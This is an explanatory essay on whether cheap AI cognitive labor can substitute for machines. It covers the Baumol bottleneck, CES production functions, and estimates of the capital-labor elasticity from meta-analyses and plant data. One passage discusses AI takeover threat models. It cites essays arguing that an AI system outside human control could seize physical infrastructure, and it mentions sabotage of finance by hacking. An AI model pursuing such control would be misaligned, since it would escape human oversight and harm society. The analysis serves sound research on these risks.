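# Cognitive labor, physical capital and the Baumol bottleneck

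## What would it mean for thinking to replace machines?

The Baumol bottleneck is an argument about how much an economy could gain from very cheap artificial intelligence. AI systems do a growing share of the work of processing information and making decisions, but most goods also require machines, manual labor, materials, land and energy. If extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of these, they will keep limiting output however cheap thinking becomes. The bottleneck is named after the economist William Baumol, who explained why activities with slow productivity growth, such as teaching or live music, become steadily more expensive relative to other things. Its severity depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly how readily producers can make do with less of one input by using more of another.

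How much more could a factory make if it had unlimited engineers and planners but got no new machines? Hendel and Spiegel (2014), in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*, studied a steel melt shop, which melts scrap in an electric furnace and casts it into billets, the bars that a rolling mill turns into reinforcing rods for concrete. For almost twelve years, between 1997 and 2008, the shop kept the same furnace, its main machine, ran day and night, and lost almost none of its workers. Its daily output still rose 91 percent, from 321 tons to 613.

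By the end, the shop ran for 96 percent of all hours, up from 78 percent. It melted 23.7 batches per full day of running, up from 17.3, and got 26.9 tons out of each batch, up from 23.6. Managers cut planned maintenance from a day a week to about eight hours every two weeks, and they experimented with the loading of scrap and the timing of tasks. Hendel and Spiegel attribute about 15 percent of the gain to investment, such as new transformers, and 18 percent to a bonus scheme. They cannot explain the other two thirds, though they think trial and error is a plausible source.

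The same furnace ended up making almost twice as much steel, but some of the limits are already visible. A shop that runs 96 percent of the time can gain only another 4 percent by running longer. On average, 88 percent of the scrap by weight became good billets, so better methods could yield at most about 14 percent more steel from a ton of scrap, and nearly doubling output took almost twice the scrap. A thousand engineers might have found the same improvements in a year, or might have found others, but no one brought in that many.

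Economists call this kind of growth the Horndal effect, after a Swedish steelworks where productivity rose about 2 percent a year from 1935 to 1950 without significant investment. Claims of growth without investment warrant some suspicion. Later research cited by Hendel and Spiegel traced a large part of the productivity growth in Second World War shipbuilding to unmeasured capital improvements, though earlier writers had credited much of that growth to learning. The melt shop itself spent about $25 million on improvements and hired 18 more workers in 2004.

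### Inputs, output and shares

Cognitive labor is processing information and deciding what to do, whether people or AI systems do it. Physical labor is work people do with their bodies, such as lifting, fitting, driving and cleaning. Many jobs mix the two. Physical capital means produced equipment and structures, such as machine tools, factories, power plants, robots and chips. Land means sites and natural resources, which nobody produces, and energy means fuel and electricity. The distinction between labor and capital matters for AI because its output is cognitive labor, while the chips it runs on are physical capital.

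A production function gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. In Hendel and Spiegel's production function for steel, the tons in a batch equal the smallest of four quantities: what the furnace can melt, a second furnace can refine, the casting machine can cast, and the supplied scrap can yield. If the furnace is the limit, a bigger casting machine adds no steel, so its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of an input while the others stay the same) is zero.

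A factor share is the fraction of the value of output paid to one input. The melt shop's cost shares are a rough approximation. Scrap took more than half of the cost, electricity about 10 percent and labor about 8 percent. In a competitive market, where each input earns its marginal product, the factor share also measures how strongly output responds to a small change in the input. One percent more of an input with an 8 percent share adds about 0.08 percent to output. This rule doesn't work for a hundredfold change, because the share itself changes as the input becomes plentiful. The direction and speed of that change depend on the elasticity of substitution.

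### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose engineering becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to machines. If firms then use about 5 percent more engineering per machine, σ is 0.5, and engineering's share of spending falls. If they use 20 percent more, σ is about 2 and the share rises.

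The usual way to put σ into a production function is the CES formula, short for constant elasticity of substitution. As *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) recounts, Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961. With cognitive labor C and physical capital K as the only inputs, it is

$$Y = \left(a\,C^{\rho} + (1-a)\,K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

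where Y is output and a is the weight on cognitive labor.

At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so the scarcer one determines output. Between 0 and 1, firms can partly substitute one input for the other but still need both, and increasing only one raises output toward a finite limit. Inputs with σ below 1 are called complements. At σ = 1, the formula becomes a product, C to the power a times K to the power 1 − a. Each input keeps a constant share, and output has no limit, though each further unit of C adds less than the one before. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes. Output grows without limit as either one grows, and the input that becomes more plentiful takes a rising share.

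An example shows how much depends on this number. The two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is 1 and each input earns half of it. Cognitive labor then rises to 100, and then to 10,000, while physical capital stays at 1.

| σ between cognitive labor and physical capital | Output when C = 100 | Output when C = 10,000 | Share paid to cognitive labor when C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
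| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2,550 | 91% |

At σ = 0.5, the second hundredfold increase in cognitive labor adds almost nothing to output, but the first doubling raises output from 1 to 1.33, a third of the gain that an infinite amount would bring. An economy that starts far below its ceiling can therefore still gain a lot. The height of the ceiling depends on the weights as well as on σ, and increasing an input with a small weight adds less to output.

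If σ stays constant at 2, as in that row of the table, a hundred units of cognitive labor would produce an output of 25 with no physical capital. This is unrealistic, because planning alone can't melt scrap. The formula holds the elasticity constant for convenience, but an elasticity that fits modest changes in the mix of inputs may fail badly at the extremes, and the debate about AI is about those extremes.

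Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. People must still decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. This makes it hard to believe that σ between transistors and the other inputs to work is far above 1. The comparison doesn't give a value for σ, though, because computers did only some of the tasks and AI can now do some of the deciding too.

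### Why the question has become practical

For most of economic history, a hundredfold rise in thinking per machine was hypothetical, because thinking came from people and the number of people grows slowly. AI has changed that. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

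The fall is steepest when a level of performance is new, at 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter after two years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) use similar data to estimate a somewhat lower rate, between fivefold and tenfold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds a much slower decline, using an index of list prices for text and code models across the whole market, adjusted for capability. The price per token, the fragment of text by which companies bill, fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimates differ largely because Epoch tracks only the cheapest model that meets a fixed performance standard, while Zhu's index includes expensive models as well as cheap ones. Zhu does not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost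 frontier and cannot test Epoch's result.

A firm that can choose the cheapest adequate model probably faces a rate closer to Epoch's. For the bottleneck argument, the difference between the two rates mostly affects timing. A given capability would become about 160 times cheaper in ten years if Zhu's rate lasted, and in two years if Epoch's did. Neither rate describes the price of cognitive labor as a whole, because people still do much of that labor and benchmark questions leave out a good deal of what they do.

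If a thirteenfold fall in price did reach all cognitive labor, then by the definition of σ, firms would use 3.6 times as much thinking per machine at σ = 0.5 and spend less on it than before. At σ = 2 they would use 169 times as much. There may well be enough supply to meet that demand. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, each using one of the most capable models.

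The answer also affects whether an actor rich only in thinking, such as a company, a state or an AI system outside human control, could get factories, weapons and power plants. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that many routes to an AI takeover involve gaining control of new physical infrastructure. A lead in AI turns into a lead in industry if cognitive labor substitutes easily for machines, but the owners of existing factories, mines and grids keep a strong position if the two are complements. In the σ = 0.5 row of the table, thinking earns 1 percent of output after its supply grows a hundredfold, which would buy few factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still win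 industrial dominance.

A low σ limits the power an actor can get by buying or building, but it makes sabotage more effective. Jones argues that where output depends on a chain of essential steps, damage to one step can greatly reduce it, so a malicious actor with superhuman programming skill could do great harm by hacking the financial system. The attacker would need few machines of their own.

### Three questions that people run together

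People arguing about the bottleneck are often answering different questions, because one side holds constant what the other lets vary. The CES table is the right tool for asking what unlimited thinking would add with today's machines and methods. Physical capital stays at 1, σ describes the substitution that known techniques allow, and any ceiling applies only to what the existing plant can produce. The gain under these conditions could come soonest, since it requires only better scheduling, fewer breakdowns and fewer mistakes.

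Methods change, however. Within a single batch at the melt shop, σ between the furnace and the scrap was zero, so an economist using only that formula would have expected no gain from more thought. Output nearly doubled anyway, because the shop shortened the batches, ran them more often and got more steel from each. In the formula, the weights and the efficiency of each input had changed. With more time, engineers can also redesign the product so that it needs less machining, or replace a worn-out machine with a better one at the same price. The gain should therefore be larger once methods adapt than it is with today's methods, but short-run estimates of σ cannot show how much larger.

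Some evidence on that longer horizon comes from Italy in the 1950s, where an American aid program offered firms management training, new machines or both. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019) compares participating firms with the many applicants excluded by an unexpected budget cut. Firms that sent managers to the United States raised their productivity by 15 percent within a year and by 49 percent over fifteen years, according to Giorcelli's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. Firms that got only machines gained for ten years and then leveled off. Firms that got both gained more than the sum of the two separate gains.

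Giorcelli calls management and machines complementary for that reason, but the finding does not show that σ is below 1. In the CES formula, raising both inputs together adds more than the sum of the separate increases at every finite σ. The Italian results do rule out know-how being a perfect substitute for equipment. The effect of management is also harder to separate from that of capital, because the better-managed firms found it easier to borrow and spent part of the money on physical capital.

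*The Industrial Explosion* makes the far bolder claim that, at this stage, human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the equal-weight example with σ = 0.5, cognitive labor alone can never more than double output. A tenfold rise would need a σ of about 1 or more, much better techniques, or many more machines. Workers with expert guidance could presumably supply some of those techniques and machines. Davidson and Hadshar describe their essay as a rough research note, so the tenfold figure should be treated as a rough estimate.

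Once machines can build machines, physical capital can grow along with cognitive labor instead of staying at 1. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that the chips and robots that replace workers are capital goods an economy can produce. Its example is a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour, and so repays its price in six weeks. This calculation leaves out power, repairs and the robot's failures, and it assumes the robot can do the job. But if such machines existed, σ between cognitive labor and physical capital would matter much less to the outcome. In the CES formula, raising both inputs a hundredfold raises output a hundredfold, whether σ is 0.5 or 2. The limits would then be how fast machines could build more machines and how much land, energy and raw material was available. A low σ is good evidence against a sudden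 leap in output from thinking alone, but it is little evidence about an economy whose robots make robots.

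## How easily do labor and capital replace each other?

Official statistics don't divide hours of work into cognitive and physical labor, so economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between all labor and all capital, which is broader than the one the bottleneck argument needs. Most of the careful estimates lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, which makes labor and capital complements. The evidence that σ is below 1 is good, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen if one input grew a thousandfold, because no economy in the data has come close to that.

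John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution, σ, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and Joan Robinson arrived at it independently a year later. Economists had no practical way to estimate it until they had the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. Solow wrote down a version of the formula in 1956, and his 1961 article with Arrow, Chenery and Minhas showed how to estimate σ from the choices firms make.

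### Reading σ from firms' choices

A firm that wants to produce as cheaply as possible adjusts its mix of machines and workers until the last dollar spent on either brings the same output. When wages rise relative to the rental price of capital, which is the yearly cost of using a machine, including interest, wear and taxes, workers become the worse buy and the firm shifts toward machines. With a CES production function, the relation is

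$$\log\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \log\frac{w}{r} + (\sigma - 1)\log\frac{A_K}{A_L}$$

where K is capital, L is labor, w is the wage and r is the rental price. The last two symbols, A_K and A_L, stand for the efficiency of each input, meaning how much useful service a machine or a worker provides. If relative efficiency never changed, an economist could plot capital per worker against the relative price, both in logarithms, and σ would be the slope.

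Many studies use only half of this relation, comparing either output per worker with the wage or output per unit of capital with the rental price. In theory both comparisons give the same σ, but in practice the estimates differ.

Researchers also draw on different sources of price differences. Plant-level studies compare factories that face different wages at the same time, or follow the same factories for years. They have many observations, and the wage differences sometimes have an outside cause, but the results describe a factory, not an economy. Time-series studies follow a country or an industry as its wages rise. They can estimate an economy-wide figure directly, but technology changes over the same years, which makes the effect of wages harder to isolate. Cross-country studies cover the widest range of wages, but rich and poor countries also differ in many other ways, including how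 efficiently they use both inputs.

### What 121 studies add up to

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) gathers 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies and codes 71 features of the data and methods behind them. The mean is 0.9 when every study counts equally, which is close enough to 1 to make many economists comfortable with the Cobb-Douglas function, the CES formula with σ = 1. But the estimates cluster near 0 and a little under 1. About three quarters lie between 0 and 1, 21 percent are above 1, and 4 percent are negative.

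The largest correction is for publication bias. A negative σ makes little sense, so a researcher who gets one tries another specification. An estimate of 1.5 may be just as wrong, but it looks plausible, so the researcher reports it. Each researcher may be acting sensibly, but together these choices bias the average published estimate upward.

If no one selected results in this way, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the precise ones. Gechert and colleagues found instead that estimates rise with their standard errors, by about 0.09 on average for each 0.1 increase in standard error. Extending this linear trend back to a standard error of zero gives a mean estimate of 0.5. Four methods that don't assume a linear trend give means between 0.43 and 0.55. The number of estimates also jumps suspiciously at the usual threshold of statistical significance, from 9 just below it to 30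 just above.

The pattern could also arise without selection if some methods produce estimates that are both noisier and legitimately higher. Gechert and colleagues tested this by using sample size to predict the standard error, and the corrected mean fell further, to 0.3. Some studies also calculate σ from other coefficients, which can skew the estimates without any selection, but leaving those studies out still gave slightly under 0.5. Gechert and colleagues also claim that researchers favor results consistent with σ = 1, but the evidence for this is much weaker because each of those tests used a dozen estimates or fewer.

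The correction for cross-country variation is smaller. Other things equal, studies that compare industries find a σ about 0.2 lower than studies that compare countries or states. Gechert and colleagues prefer the industry comparisons, citing Marc Nerlove's 1967 argument that places with high wages also tend to differ in efficiency and product prices, which can push the estimate up. One could object that industry comparisons may miss some of the substitution that happens when an economy buys less from its labor-intensive industries.

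The remaining correction is for which price a study uses. Studies that use only the wage find a mean σ of 1.1, while those that use only the rental price of capital find 0.5. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the gap is still almost 0.3. Studies that estimate several equations together get results close to those from the rental price alone, so Gechert and colleagues treat the wage-only estimates as too high. This correction is the most debatable because economists don't observe the rental price of most machines and instead construct it from interest rates, depreciation and taxes. Random error in that price pulls the estimate of σ toward zero, so the rental-price estimates may be too low. The joint estimates only partly address this concern, because many of them use the same constructed price.

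Accepting all three corrections gives an estimate of 0.3. Gechert and colleagues got the same figure when they predicted the result of an ideal study from the features of the real ones, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.6. With country-level data, the prediction is 0.5, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81. For short-run responses it is −0.11, which is impossible as a true value and suggests how rough these predictions are. The 0.5 that remains after correcting for publication bias alone is a safer estimate, since it doesn't depend on a view about which methods are best.

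*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) analyzes 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the American economy. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and it also rejects a value of 1. According to Gechert and colleagues, no earlier work had dealt with publication bias in this literature, which may be why the American range reaches higher. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the spread among estimates to assumptions about technological change, while Gechert and colleagues find that those assumptions make little difference. Both surveys are consistent with a value around 0.5 or 0.6, but many of the underlying studies reuse the same data, so neither survey amounts to thousands of independent measurements.

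### From one factory to an economy

The σ of a whole economy can differ greatly from the σ measured in its factories. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy could behave as though σ were 1 even if every producer used labor and capital in fixed proportions. When wages rise in such an economy, no factory changes its methods, but factories that rely more on machines can undercut those that rely more on workers. Customers switch to the cheaper producers, so the economy as a whole uses more capital per worker.

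Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured both effects for US manufacturing. Their main source was a census of more than 180,000 plants, taken every five years. They compared plants across commuting zones (groups of counties within which people travel to work), because similar workers earn more in some zones than in others. These wage gaps barely changed from one decade to the next, so the plants had had time to adapt. Plants in high-wage zones spent a smaller proportion of their costs on capital than plants elsewhere. The proportions would be the same if σ were 1, and the difference implies a plant-level σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

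High wages might reflect better local technology, which would distort the result, so Oberfield and Raval also used wage differences with other causes. For example, people accept lower pay where the climate is pleasant, and factory wages rise when other local industries are hiring. These estimates were between 0.3 and 0.6. Comparing only plants owned by the same firm gave a higher figure, between 0.55 and 0.65, though firms that even out pay across their plants would bias that comparison toward 1.

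In the simplest version of their model, the aggregate elasticity is a weighted average:

$$\sigma_{\text{aggregate}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}} + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how readily customers switch between plants when prices change. The weight χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of inputs, from 0 if they all use the same mix to 1 if some use only capital and the rest only labor. Oberfield and Raval found that χ averaged 0.1 within industries. Customers switch readily, but plants often respond to a wage rise by buying more materials, which dampens the effect. Allowing for materials replaces ε with a figure that averaged 2.9 in 1987. A plant-level σ of 0.43 then gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68, for a typical industry.

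Accounting for switching between industries raised the estimate for all of manufacturing only slightly, to 0.72. At least for manufacturing, this largely answers the objection that comparisons between industries leave out part of an economy's substitution. Across all years the sector's σ was between 0.5 and 0.7, and it had fallen to 0.54 by 2007. A version of the model in which plants open and close gives an average range of 0.35 to 0.65. Services, which make up most of the American economy, may be different.

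### The same figures can fit very different values

Estimating σ from one country's history is harder than estimating it from factories in different towns, which share a national supply of machines and methods. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in 1978 that a single country's data on output, inputs and their marginal products cannot separate σ from the bias of technical change, which is the tendency of new technology to favor one input over the other. Firms may use more machines per worker because wages rose or because the technology changed, and the historical record contains only the combined result.

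American data fit a σ of about 1.9 and a σ of 0.5 equally well, depending on what is assumed about technology. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that capital per unit of labor in the private sector grew about 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages grew about 0.9 percent a year relative to the rental price of capital. If technology favored neither input, σ must have been about 1.9, the ratio of the two growth rates. If σ was 0.5, the change in prices accounts for only 0.45 of the 1.7 points. The rest would follow if labor's efficiency grew 2.5 points a year faster than capital's, because when labor and capital are complements, firms need more capital per worker as workers become more efficient.

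If σ is as low as 0.5, the efficiency of American capital must have fallen by almost 1 percent a year for 34 years, and it seems odd that machines would keep getting worse. Young calculates that σ would have to exceed 1.38, which would make labor and capital substitutes, for neither input to have become less efficient. Automation is another possible explanation for the apparent decline. When machines take over tasks from workers, the same stock of capital has to cover more tasks. If the tasks are complements, capital appears less productive per unit even while each machine improves.

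Every estimate therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. Young uses figures for 61 industries and assumes that unexpected changes in the efficiency of one input are unrelated to those in the others. This gives a σ of around 0.5 between labor and capital. He calls the assumption "heroic" and later relaxes it to test his other conclusions, but he holds σ fixed when he does. Oberfield and Raval assume that climate and the fortunes of other local industries affect factories only through wages. That seems easier to believe, and it is reassuring that such different assumptions lead to similar values.

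A third approach, normalization, expresses every quantity relative to a base point so that researchers can estimate σ together with the growth of each input's efficiency. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* (Gechert, Havránek and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of their survey, describes this as a way around the impossibility result. Estimates of σ that use normalization are about 0.3 lower on average. Young objects that the leading versions also require efficiency to follow a steady trend, whereas in the American data it moves irregularly.

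### Why labor's falling share does not settle the matter

Between 1970 and 2011, labor's share of income fell from about 73 to 55 percent in US manufacturing and from about 70 to 62 percent in the US economy as a whole. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that cheaper capital goods were a major cause of the worldwide decline. That explanation requires σ to be above 1. They estimated it at 1.25, using differences between countries in how capital prices changed. Thomas Piketty's explanation, which relies on capital accumulation, also requires σ to be above 1.

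Economists cannot confirm these explanations from the falling labor share, because it follows from the same quantities and prices that left σ undetermined. In Young's figures, capital's income rose about 0.8 percent a year relative to labor's. With a σ of 1.9, rising wages explain the whole increase. With a σ of 0.5, rising wages would have lowered capital's relative income by about 0.45 percent a year, and biased technical change would have raised it by 1.25 percent. Economists who already know σ can use the labor share to work out the bias of technology, but they cannot work out either one from the share alone.

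Oberfield and Raval separated the effect of wages and capital prices on labor's share of manufacturing income from the effect of everything else. At their estimate of σ, these prices raised labor's share by about 0.1 percentage points a year before 2000 and by almost as much afterward, yet the share fell much faster after 2000. Even when they set σ to 2, the part of the decline that prices could not explain accelerated after 2000. So whichever value of σ is right, something other than the price of capital must have changed.

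Glover and Short (2020) argue that omitted variables biased the 1.25 estimate upward, and their own estimates from similar data imply that labor and capital are complements. The 1.25 estimate also comes from comparisons between countries, which tend to give high values. Piketty's argument concerns income after depreciation, and the few studies that measure σ on that basis find values about 0.4 lower than the rest, according to Gechert and colleagues. A σ above 1 is still possible for the whole economy, but most of the evidence is against it.

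### More time allows more substitution

An existing factory can adjust little to a wage rise until its machines wear out, but a new competitor can design its plant around the new wage. Oberfield and Raval followed plants from one census to the next and found a short-run σ of 0.21, rising to 0.34 once the plants had fully adjusted. These figures leave out plants that open or close and customers who switch suppliers, both of which add to long-run substitution. In the survey by Gechert and colleagues, explicitly short-run estimates are almost 0.4 lower than long-run ones.

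Firms can also adjust by automating tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a good as requiring many tasks, each of which either a worker or a machine can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but when wages rise, firms give more of them to machines. The elasticity between labor and capital is therefore higher than the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat published estimates of the labor-capital elasticity as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, which they set at 0.3.

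Over still longer periods, inventors respond to prices too. If σ is below 1 with existing technology, they gain more by improving the scarcer input. In Oberfield and Raval's model, this response raises the long-run σ toward 1 but not past it. If the model is right, labor and capital remain complements even after inventors adapt. The ceiling on output could still be far higher than short-run estimates imply, because it rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

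### From a doubling to a thousandfold

How much the exact elasticity matters depends on how much labor increases. The table applies the CES formula to an economy where labor initially receives 60 percent of income, close to its recent share in the United States. Output starts at 1, capital and technology stay fixed, and both physical and cognitive labor increase.

| σ between labor and capital | Where the value comes from | Output if labor doubles | Output if labor grows a thousandfold |
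|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues, all corrections | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Gechert and colleagues, publication bias only | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | Oberfield and Raval, top of their range | 1.48 | 7.1 |
| 0.87 | Knoblach and colleagues, top of their range | 1.50 | 26 |
| 1.25 | Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.53 | 169 |

If labor doubles, a σ of 0.7 and a σ of 1.25 give outputs that differ by only about 4 percent, which a modest change in technology could easily hide. If labor increases a thousandfold, the higher σ gives more than twenty times as much output. The middle rows also show that the ceiling on output varies widely even when σ is below 1. At 0.87, the ceiling is about 460 times the starting level, too high to matter for a long time, while at 0.5 it is only 2.5 times the starting level.

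The historical data cover roughly the first of these columns. Over the 34 years that Young studied, capital per unit of labor rose by a factor of about 1.8, which is less than one doubling. A thousandfold change is about ten doublings. Comparisons between towns or countries widen the range of wages, but by far less than a factor of a thousand. Economists estimate the slope of firms' response near the mix of inputs they already use. Oberfield and Raval define their aggregate elasticity as the response to a small change in prices, and they don't claim to know the shape of the production function farther out.

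The CES formula keeps σ constant over this whole range, but σ may drift even over a few decades, and the evidence on its direction conflicts. Oberfield and Raval find that it has declined in American manufacturing. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, by Jerbashian, finds a value below 1 but rising in European countries. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates across the literature drift upward by about 0.004 a year, a rate at which they would take some 175 years to reach 1. Over ten doublings, σ could fall as firms run out of ways to use more workers on the same machines. It could also rise if an extreme abundance of labor made it worthwhile to develop new methods.

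Historically, capital has mostly grown faster than labor, so the evidence mainly shows how well machines replace scarce workers. Cheap AI would do the reverse, making labor abundant and machines scarce, and an economy that easily replaces labor with machines might not easily replace machines with labor. AI would also multiply only the cognitive part of what these studies call labor. A single σ for all labor cannot describe a thousandfold increase in thinking that adds no human manual labor.

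## Does cognitive work replace machines or depend on them?

No one has measured σ between cognitive labor and machines across a whole economy, and the estimates for labor and capital are only a proxy. Capital, like labor, is a mixture, and includes accounting software as well as welding torches. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), economy-wide capital combines too many types to be informative about AI.

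Labor can be divided into physical labor and human thought, and capital into machines and software. The bottleneck argument depends on how far thought and software, taken together, can make up for a shortage of machines and physical labor. The evidence leans toward the two groups being complements, but most of it is indirect, and the models that people cite most directly on this question assume the answer.

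### Brawn and brains

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, argue from physics that making anything requires physical action, which uses energy, and information to direct that action. They call whatever performs the action hardware, whether it is an arm, a crane or a chip, and whatever supplies the instructions software, including a human worker's thoughts. Inputs within each category can replace one another, since an arm and a crane can lift the same beam, and a person and a program can give identical instructions. They treat hardware and software as complements because instructions have no physical effect without hardware to carry them out. They still allow some substitution between the two, since better instructions can reduce the hardware needed.

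The physical argument implies that output needs at least some hardware, which rules out a σ that stays above 1 at the extremes. The model also assumes that σ is below 1, which puts a ceiling on what more software can add. The physical argument doesn't establish this, because at σ = 1 output also falls to zero without hardware, yet there is no such ceiling.

The definition of hardware also affects what a ceiling would mean. Growiec and colleagues count a truck designed to carry twice the load as more hardware, not better software. Their ceiling therefore applies to a fixed capacity for physical action and excludes anything cognitive work could add by designing more capable machines for the same money.

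To measure the four inputs in the United States from 1968 to 2019, they scored almost 1,000 occupations by how manual the work was and combined the scores with hours worked. For capital, they counted buildings as hardware and intellectual property as software, and divided each kind of equipment between the two according to the occupations that use it. By this measure, cognitive work made up 64 percent of labor in 2019, and software made up 48 percent of capital. The software figure looks high, and it depends on an assumption they call tentative, that people in cognitive jobs use equipment that is mostly software.

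They chose their σ of 0.83 between hardware and software rather than estimating it. They set it, along with the model's other parameters, so that the model would roughly reproduce average growth, labor's share of income and the small wage premium for cognitive work. They also allowed only values of σ below 1, so they could not have found hardware and software to be substitutes, whatever the data.

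The data would have been weak evidence about σ in any case. Software grew 3.5 percent a year and hardware 1.8 percent, but 1.5 points of software's growth is technical progress that Growiec and colleagues assumed to be constant. Without it, the two would have grown at nearly the same rate, and it is hard to estimate how well one input replaces another when their ratio hardly changes. In a variant that lets the content of jobs change over time, software grew 3.9 percent a year and hardware only 0.7 percent, yet the calibrated σ was still 0.83. Growiec and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the facts they matched don't constrain σ very much.

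The exercise is more useful as a record of how the inputs changed. In the main version, cognitive work accounted for about 42 percent of American growth, software for 28 percent, physical capital for 24 percent and physical labor for 6 percent. Even these figures depend on the chosen parameters.

### A ceiling built on a borrowed number

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, reach a similar model from robotics and neuroscience. In those fields, an effector is anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes an effector less wasteful, but more intelligence adds nothing once the effector reaches its mechanical limit. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In their examples, better teaching materials still need a teacher and a classroom, and a smarter controller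 can raise a car factory's output only until the machines reach their limits.

The model has a physical sector with output P and an intelligence sector with output I, each of which uses both labor and capital. Work belongs to the physical sector if someone must do it in person, so surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they take a lot of thought. The CES formula combines P and I, with a weight τ on P.

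If σ is below 1 and P stays fixed, unlimited intelligence raises output only to τ^(1/ρ) times P, where ρ is (σ − 1)/σ as before. In one of Kording and Marinescu's simulations, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while the stock of AI capital doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off. In another, with σ set to 1.33 and AI capital doubling every two years, wages dip before AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks and afterwards grow without limit.

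Kording and Marinescu say that no one has measured σ between the two sectors. For their main results they use 0.6, the middle of the range that Oberfield and Raval estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The table shows how much the results depend on σ. Both sectors start with an output of 1, physical output stays at 1, and τ is 0.2, as in their baseline.

| σ between physical and intelligence output | Where the value comes from | Output if intelligence grows a thousandfold | Ceiling on output |
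|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Kording and Marinescu, lowest value tried | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | Kording and Marinescu, baseline | 10.5 | 11 |
| 0.7 | Oberfield and Raval, top of their range | 28 | 43 |
| 0.83 | Growiec and colleagues | 97 | 3,125 |
| 0.9 | Kording and Marinescu, highest value tried below 1 | 154 | about 2 million |

The gains from intelligence level off in every row, but a ceiling of two million times today's output would hardly matter in practice. The ceiling also depends on the weight, which Kording and Marinescu set at 0.2 to illustrate a path in which wages first rise and then fall. With the weight of 0.44 that Growiec and colleagues put on hardware, the ceiling drops to 3.4 times today's output when σ is 0.6 and to 61 times when σ is 0.83.

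The manufacturing estimate also may not describe this pair of inputs. Oberfield and Raval's measure of factory labor includes manual workers, whom Kording and Marinescu place in the physical sector. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that the estimate concerns traditional capital, not AI. Its model sets σ between physical capital and a bundle of AI and workers at 1, which removes the ceiling. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes a value below 1 for nearly the same pair.

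Kording and Marinescu offer some evidence that intelligence saturates. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, but information technology's contribution to growth peaked in the 1990s and 2000s at no more than one percentage point a year. In a representative survey of American adults in late 2024, respondents reported time savings from generative AI equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours. Both facts fit a low σ, but they fit slow adoption and the tools' limited abilities equally well, and neither is enough to tell whether σ is 0.6 or 0.9.

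### Estimates that split the inputs

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) used data on Korean firms and their establishments to estimate separate elasticities for software and equipment. They found a σ of 0.6 between equipment and labor, which makes them complements, and 1.6 between software and labor, which makes them substitutes. A 2022 draft by Aum and Shin gave 0.5 and 1.7, and a seminar notice from ZEW, a German research institute, gave 0.3 and 1.6. The highest equipment estimate is twice the lowest, but all three are below 1.

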